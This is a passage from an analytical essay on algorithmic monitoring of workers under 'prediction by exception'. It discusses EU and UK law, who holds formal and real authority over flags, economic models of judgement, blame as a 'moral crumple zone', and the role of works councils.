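The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, avoids this problem because it covers systems that "take or support" decisions. A person must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. The platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect, and if the worker asks for a review, it must reply within two weeks. Staff who oversee the system must have the authority to override it, and the platform may not punish them for doing so. These rules protect self-employed workers as well as employees.

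Under the directive, the three successful Uber drivers would have received reasons on the day they lost their accounts, whether or not anyone in Krakow had really looked at the flags. But the directive covers only digital labour platforms, so it would not help the cashier. Member states have until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law, and drivers generally cannot rely on it against a private company until their country does. James Farrar, the ADCU's general secretary, predicted in 2023 that the directive would be a "pointless paper tiger" unless governments enforced it.

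The EU's AI Act, which also applies to ordinary employers, classes AI that monitors and evaluates workers as high-risk. Developers must design such a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, resist automation bias and override it. Employers must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must tell workers and their representatives about the system before using it.

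The Act exempts some AI that plays a minor, preparatory role in a decision, but never a system that profiles people. Software that compares a worker's behaviour with a baseline almost certainly profiles that worker, so an employer is very unlikely to qualify for the exemption by arguing that the software only flags cases.

The Act also partly fills the gap that Metikoš identified in 2023, which was that the draft gave affected people no right to an explanation. The final version gives them that right when an employer makes a decision "on the basis of" the output of a high-risk system, even if a manager had the last word. The manager would have to explain the software's role and the main reasons for the decision.

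Workers will have to wait for much of this, because the EU has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027. The right to an explanation depends on the same classification, so it is unlikely to be much use before then. The Act may also not cover some simple systems, because it does not treat software as AI if it only applies rules that people wrote. A rule such as Amazon's ten-minute limit for idle time could therefore fall outside the Act, even though a neural network that flagged the same workers would be covered.

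Dismissal law, an older protection, applies whether or not the employer used software. In Britain, an employee who qualifies to claim unfair dismissal can take the employer to a tribunal. If she was dismissed for suspected theft, the employer has to show that it believed she stole, but does not have to prove that she did. The tribunal considers whether the employer had reasonable grounds for that belief after a reasonable investigation. A manager who dismissed the cashier without checking the rota would find that hard to defend.

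Uber drivers often lack this protection. In January 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal declined to classify all of them as employees, according to Eurofound's *Uber ruling* (2026). The GDPR applies to them whatever their contract says, which is one reason so many of their disputes have been about data.

The cashier could also cite the software's track record at a tribunal. If her employer knew that four in five flags were wrong and dismissed her because of one, it would struggle to show reasonable grounds. She would first have to obtain that figure, and her employer may not have a reliable one.

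## Who holds the power

If the cashier takes her case to a tribunal, she brings it against her employer, because she cannot sue the software. In one version of her argument, Phoebe Moore places the power with the machines rather than the employer. She argues that prediction by exception reverses the relationship between the two, making people a resource for machines, because machine activity triggers human behaviour. On this view, the analyst at head office serves the software, since he opens the cashier's file only when a flag arrives.

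*OSH and the Future of Work*, the paper that EU-OSHA published, defines prediction by exception without the claim and concludes that the method can improve decisions in human resources. Moore's later chapter for BBVA OpenMind also gives the definition without the claim, though it ends with a warning about a horizon "where machines are in command". Neither text explains why she left the claim out, so it can be judged only on its own argument.

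### What a trigger can do

The argument depends on the unstated premise that starting an action gives power over the person who carries it out. A smoke alarm is a counterexample. It can make tenants leave a block of flats, but it has no power over them. They leave because there may be a fire, and a tenant who finds that there isn't one can go back inside.

A maid in a large Victorian house could lose her job for ignoring the kitchen bells, so a bell carried a command, but the command came from the person upstairs who had rung it. Whether a trigger carries power, and whose, depends on what happens to people who ignore it and who decides that.

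An example in Moore's EU-OSHA paper comes close to her claim. Some factory workers each look after one machine and receive its status updates on a smartphone or laptop at home. They feel compelled to read the updates outside working hours. But the pressure comes from what they believe the employer wants. If the employer told them that nobody expected a reply before eight in the morning, they could ignore the same updates until then.

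Agrawal and colleagues, the economists who introduced the term "prediction by exception", point out in a 2018 paper that each time a person overrules a prediction, the software gains data to learn from. With enough examples, it can learn to predict when people will intervene, and those predictions can replace their judgement. A company could have the software make more predictions than it needs to, in order to collect more examples of people's judgement. The analyst who clears the cashier is then helping to train a system that may later do his job.

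The company owns that system and saves the analyst's salary, so it treats him as a resource. But he has some power too, because the method depends on a willing trainer. Agrawal and colleagues note that workers who expect to lose their jobs to the software have a reason to sabotage its training.

### Control of the agenda

Moore's claim would be better if it were about selection instead of the trigger. Political scientists have argued since the early 1960s that power includes the ability to keep a matter from coming up for decision. For example, a committee chair who loses every vote can still get her way on the subjects she leaves off the agenda.

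Whoever selects the cases settles most of the outcomes before the analysts review anyone. In the example company, the analysts can clear all 244 people in their queue, but they can't clear or investigate the other 9,756, whose cases never reach them.

The choice of what to look for matters even more than the choice of people. The clothing chain's tills record when each cashier is logged in. Suppose some cashiers keep serving customers for twenty minutes after their paid shift ends. The company could use these login records to flag shop managers whose staff regularly work unpaid. If it flags only refunds, head office will hear about a cashier who may have taken €30 but not about a manager who saves the company €300 a month through unpaid work, even if nobody suppresses a complaint.

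When monitoring software flags refunds but not unpaid work, the people who bought and configured it made that choice, perhaps without considering the alternative. Prediction by exception makes this power easy to overlook, because a reviewer who sees a full queue may assume that it contains everything important.

### Formal and real authority

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) explain how a person can keep the right to make a decision and still lose control of it. They call the right to decide formal authority, and effective control over decisions real authority. Real authority depends on who has the information. A director who must approve every purchase but knows nothing about the equipment will usually sign whatever the engineer recommends. In Aghion and Tirole's theory, a subordinate has more real authority when the superior is overloaded or the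 decision is urgent, because the superior has less chance to find out whether the recommendation is good.

Taylor's assistant, who marked the exceptions to save the manager's time, would have had some of this authority. Under prediction by exception, software takes the assistant's place, and how much control the reviewer keeps varies from case to case:

- If the analyst sees only the cashier's name and score, he may overrule the flag but has no grounds for doing so. He has formal authority alone.
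- If he can open the rota but has four minutes, he has real authority only over the flags he has time to check. In the earlier example, two analysts could check 64 of the 244 flags properly in a day. They decide the other 180 by following the score or guessing.
- If he has the rota and enough time, but his manager reprimands him whenever he closes a high-scoring case, the manager has taken the real authority.
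- If a warehouse supervisor walks over to a worker and finds a broken scanner, he knows something the software does not, and he can act on it. He has real authority, although a machine called him there.

In the second case, the analysts decide the outcome for 64 of the company's 10,000 workers, or 0.64 per cent. Yet the company can truthfully say that a person decides every case in which it acts.

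An analyst can agree with the software and still be in control, since some flags are right. A better test of control is to plant cases in which the score contradicts the facts. If he still follows the score, his authority is only formal.

Moore's remedy is an approach called "human in command", and she writes in her BBVA chapter that human intelligence should take precedence over machines. This does not settle who holds the power. A rule that gives a person the last word guarantees formal authority, but to use it the person also needs the rota, the time and a manager who will accept their answer.

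The comparison with a human subordinate has a limit, however. An engineer may recommend expensive equipment because he would enjoy using it. Agrawal and colleagues, who apply the theory to machines, say they need not worry about a conflicted or unmotivated subordinate, because the machine makes its predictions regardless. The software has no interests of its own, but the people behind it do, and when the reviewer loses real authority, much of it passes to them. A security manager whose budget depends on the number of threats found has a reason to prefer a low threshold, and so does a vendor who wants the product to look useful.

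### Employers behind the machine

Labour-process theory, which goes back to Marx, would have predicted this. An employer buys a worker's time without knowing how much work it will get in return, so managers look for ways to direct, evaluate and discipline people. Kellogg, Valentine and Christin (2020) argue in *Algorithms at Work* that employers now use algorithms for all three. A flag is a form of evaluation, and it worries the cashier because her employer can then discipline her. On this account, employers, not the machine, hold the power, and they use the machine to exercise it.

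The theory explains why the chain flags refunds and ignores unpaid work. It also explains a change Moore describes in factories that make small custom orders. Headsets or tablets show workers how to do each task as it comes up, so they need less training, and only the people who design the instructions still need the skill. A worker who knew more than her manager about assembling a product had real authority over how she did it, even if no rule gave her any. Once the knowledge is in the headset, she can lose that authority without any change to her contract.

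The theory is less helpful with results that nobody chose. For example, when slower pickers leave and a warehouse recalculates its baseline, the threshold rises without any manager deciding to raise it. A defender of the theory could reply that the employer benefits from the rise and has ample opportunity to correct it. That makes the employer responsible but does not show that it intended the rise, and a company that failed to notice the rise may respond to a complaint quite differently from one that planned it.

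In her published conclusion, Moore attributes the risks to workers' safety and health to how employers and others implement AI, not to AI itself. This is closer to the labour-process view than to her reversal claim.

### Whether judgement gains value

The economists are more hopeful about the people in the chain, since they expect better prediction to make human judgement more valuable. In *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) assume that judgement takes time and effort, as when a bank works out how bad it would be to refuse an honest customer's payment. They find that this holds as long as that work isn't too difficult.

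In their 2018 model, this depends on the kind of judgement. The model can be applied to a company deciding whether to discipline a cashier suspected of breaking the refund rules. Leaving her alone is worth 0. Disciplining her is worth 100 if she broke the rules and −200 if she did not, and the two are equally likely. In a tenth of cases, a hidden reason not to act, such as an instruction from her manager, lowers the value of disciplining her for a real breach from 100 to −50. In another tenth, a hidden reason to act raises it to 250.

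| Share of cases in which the software reveals whether she broke the rules | Value per case of someone who spots reasons not to act | Value per case of someone who spots reasons to act |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 2.0 | 0.5 |

Better monitoring software should make a company value reviewers who know when to hold back. A company whose software reveals little already leaves most people alone, so another reason to do so changes nothing. Once the software reveals a lot, the company disciplines everyone it knows to have broken the rules, and a reviewer who has heard about the manager's instruction can prevent a serious mistake.

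But a valuable skill does not always give power to the person who used to exercise it. The 2019 chapter discusses radiologists, who make predictions from scans that machines may soon make instead. It leaves open whether radiologists or people later in the process will make the remaining judgements. In the clothing chain, the managers who chose the figure of six refunds in a hundred had already made a judgement about honest cashiers and thieves. Easier prediction may have made their judgement more valuable and the analyst's less valuable.

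In the economists' own model, people also give up decisions that they would have made better than the software. Suppose an analyst who reviews ten kinds of flag notices half of the good reasons not to act, but would notice 80 per cent if he reviewed only five kinds. A mistake costs the employer 1,000 for the five kinds that can lead to dismissal and 100 for the five that lead to a warning letter. If each kind has one such reason to find every week, the analyst saves the employer 2,750 a week by reviewing all ten and 4,000 by reviewing only the dismissals. The employer therefore saves more by letting the software send the warning letters unchecked, even though the analyst would have stopped some of the wrong ones.

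Under certain conditions, people leave a wider range of decisions to the machine when predictions improve. They also do so when the share of cases where judgement matters most rises, because they then concentrate on those cases.

In this model, the decision-maker's own gains and losses determine which decisions the machine takes over. If a letter is wrong, the employer may lose 100 and the worker may lose a bonus or a promotion. Software will therefore tend to gain real authority over decisions that matter little to the employer, including some that matter a lot to the worker.

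Agrawal and colleagues mention privacy as one limit on this process. If people withhold information from a machine, it predicts less well, and people have to rely more on human judgement. An employer that doesn't record short pauses has to ask a supervisor how somebody is working. Restricting what the software records can therefore protect workers' privacy and also return real authority to supervisors.

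### The decisions that carry power

Six decisions determine most of what a system does to a worker. The table shows the usual pattern, as far as one can be inferred from the software manuals and the cases of Amazon, Uber and BT.

| Decision | Who usually makes it | What others can do |
|---|---|---|
| What to record | The vendor sets the options and senior management chooses among them | Workers can sometimes avoid or fake a record |
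| What counts as normal | The vendor, through default settings, unless management changes them | Supervisors can point out an unsuitable comparison |
| Where to set the threshold | Senior management, often on the vendor's recommendation | Workers can try to stay inside it, if they know it |
| Whom to notify | Senior management | Supervisors can pass a warning on informally |
| Who may overrule a flag | Senior management, which may give the power to supervisors or analysts | Workers can supply the facts |
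| Who can switch the system off | Senior management | Regulators and courts can order it, and a vendor can withdraw a product |

Workers make none of these decisions alone, and supervisors usually make only those that management delegates to them. The vendor's influence is easy to underestimate because a company that accepts the default settings may not realise that the vendor has made a choice. For example, a customer that kept the default comparison in Microsoft's insider-risk software in effect let Microsoft decide that the customer's sales staff were unusual.

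People even further from the workplace may make some of these choices. According to Moore's EU-OSHA paper, a committee of the International Organization for Standardization worked in 2018 and 2019 on a standard for workplace dashboards, including how employers gather and use data from workers. Representatives of the software company SAP participated actively. If such a standard shapes the defaults, a vendor's engineer on the committee could have more influence over the cashier's baseline than her shop manager does.

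### How much discretion supervisors have

Dencik and colleagues heard about both lenient supervisors and micromanagers at BT and Teleperformance. These supervisors had real authority over what a flag led to, which suggests that the software was not in control. If it had been, workers under the same system would have received much the same treatment.

Supervisors had little discretion, since a lenient one could ignore a late break but could not change the target. If the system keeps a record of the break, a stricter successor can bring it up a month later. Discretion can also leave workers vulnerable to a manager who already dislikes them.

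Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. On average, the more often managers appeared to go against the test's recommendations, the worse their hires were. The managers were probably biased or mistaken in many of these cases. The result may not apply to monitoring flags, because a supervisor who has worked beside somebody for a year knows far more about them than a manager does after an interview. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a person who overrules a machine has seen something the machine missed.

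A company can also reduce supervisors' discretion without changing the rules, by monitoring how they use it. Suppose head office applies prediction by exception to the supervisors who review cases, and flags anyone who dismisses an unusual share. Only 18 per cent of the software's flags on workers are right, so a careful supervisor should dismiss about 82 per cent of them. If most others are in a hurry and dismiss only 50 per cent, head office will flag the careful supervisor. He can still overrule the software, but he now has a reason to do so less often.

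### Who takes the blame

The person blamed when an automated system fails may have had little control over it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, a human operator can absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of Elish's cases is the Air France flight that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot had disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly the plane with unreliable instrument readings.

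The analyst is in a similar position. Even if he is right about nine flags in ten, he will fail to clear about 20 innocent people and let four or five thieves go across his 244 cases. His name is on every file, but none names the managers who set the threshold, which produced 199 false alarms and left five thieves unflagged.

Sometimes a person other than the analyst has the least control. For example, a warehouse worker whose scanner breaks may have to explain a fault she could neither prevent nor repair. In a BBVA chapter, Moore asks whether managers will become less accountable as people credit machines with human abilities. A manager can already avoid explaining his own decision by saying that "the system flagged her."

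People can also use Elish's term to excuse too much. An analyst who had the rota, an hour to read it and permission to close the case deserves blame if he didn't open the rota. Before asking why he got the answer wrong, investigators of a wrongful dismissal should therefore establish what he could see and how long he had. They should ask the same about the people who chose the threshold, who will usually have had months.

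### Moving power to workers

In *Capitalism's mirror stage*, Moore (2020) imagines workers taking over the "control rooms" of their workplaces by deciding which tools and processes to apply. This idea is more practical than her reversal claim because it concerns the decisions in the table.

Under German law, an employer whose employees have elected a works council needs the council's agreement before using technology that can monitor their behaviour or performance. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board decides. This gives workers a say before the system flags anyone, whereas individual rights to an explanation or a review mostly help after the harm has begun. But many workplaces, especially small ones, have no council.

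A council could negotiate over the threshold. For any step beyond an initial check, it could insist that the employer count the worker's losses, which raised the threshold from 1 per cent to 29 per cent in the earlier example. It could also require the employer to suspend any type of flag when fewer than half of the reviewed cases are right. The example company's software would fail that test immediately. The parties would need an independent check of a sample of the reviews, because reviewers might otherwise uphold more flags to keep the system running.

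A council's consent means little if it doesn't understand what it is agreeing to, and Moore's paper suggests that councils often don't. If a council has never seen the false alarm rate, the vendor and the managers who have the figures hold the real authority over the system, despite the council's formal role. Since 2021, German councils have had a clearer right to bring in an outside expert when they assess AI, which should help.

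Negotiation can also fail some of the workers it is meant to protect. The 40 pickers who handle heavy goods have few votes among 1,000, and their colleagues may accept a baseline that suits everybody else. A council that presses for high thresholds in every case could leave victims of harassment less protected.

Unions can negotiate limits on what employers may do in response to a flag. In the United States, the contract between the delivery company UPS and the Teamsters union has restricted dismissals based solely on satellite tracking, with an exception for dishonesty. A clause like that would protect a driver whose route looked slow, but not the cashier, because her employer suspects her of theft.

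Evidence that these arrangements work is encouraging but indirect. Officials at the German union IG Metall told Moore that stress tended to rise when employers introduced technology without enough training or dialogue with workers. The officials see many workplaces, but they have an interest in that conclusion. *The Global Call Center Report* (2007), a survey of 17 countries by Holman, Batt and Holtgrewe, found better jobs in countries with stronger labour institutions, such as Germany, than in countries such as the United States. Its measure of job quality included how much discretion agents had and how closely employers monitored them.

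Those countries differ in many other ways, and the survey took place before software could score every call. A more direct test would compare similar workplaces before and after a council gained a say over thresholds. It would count false alarms and missed cases as well as ask workers how they felt.
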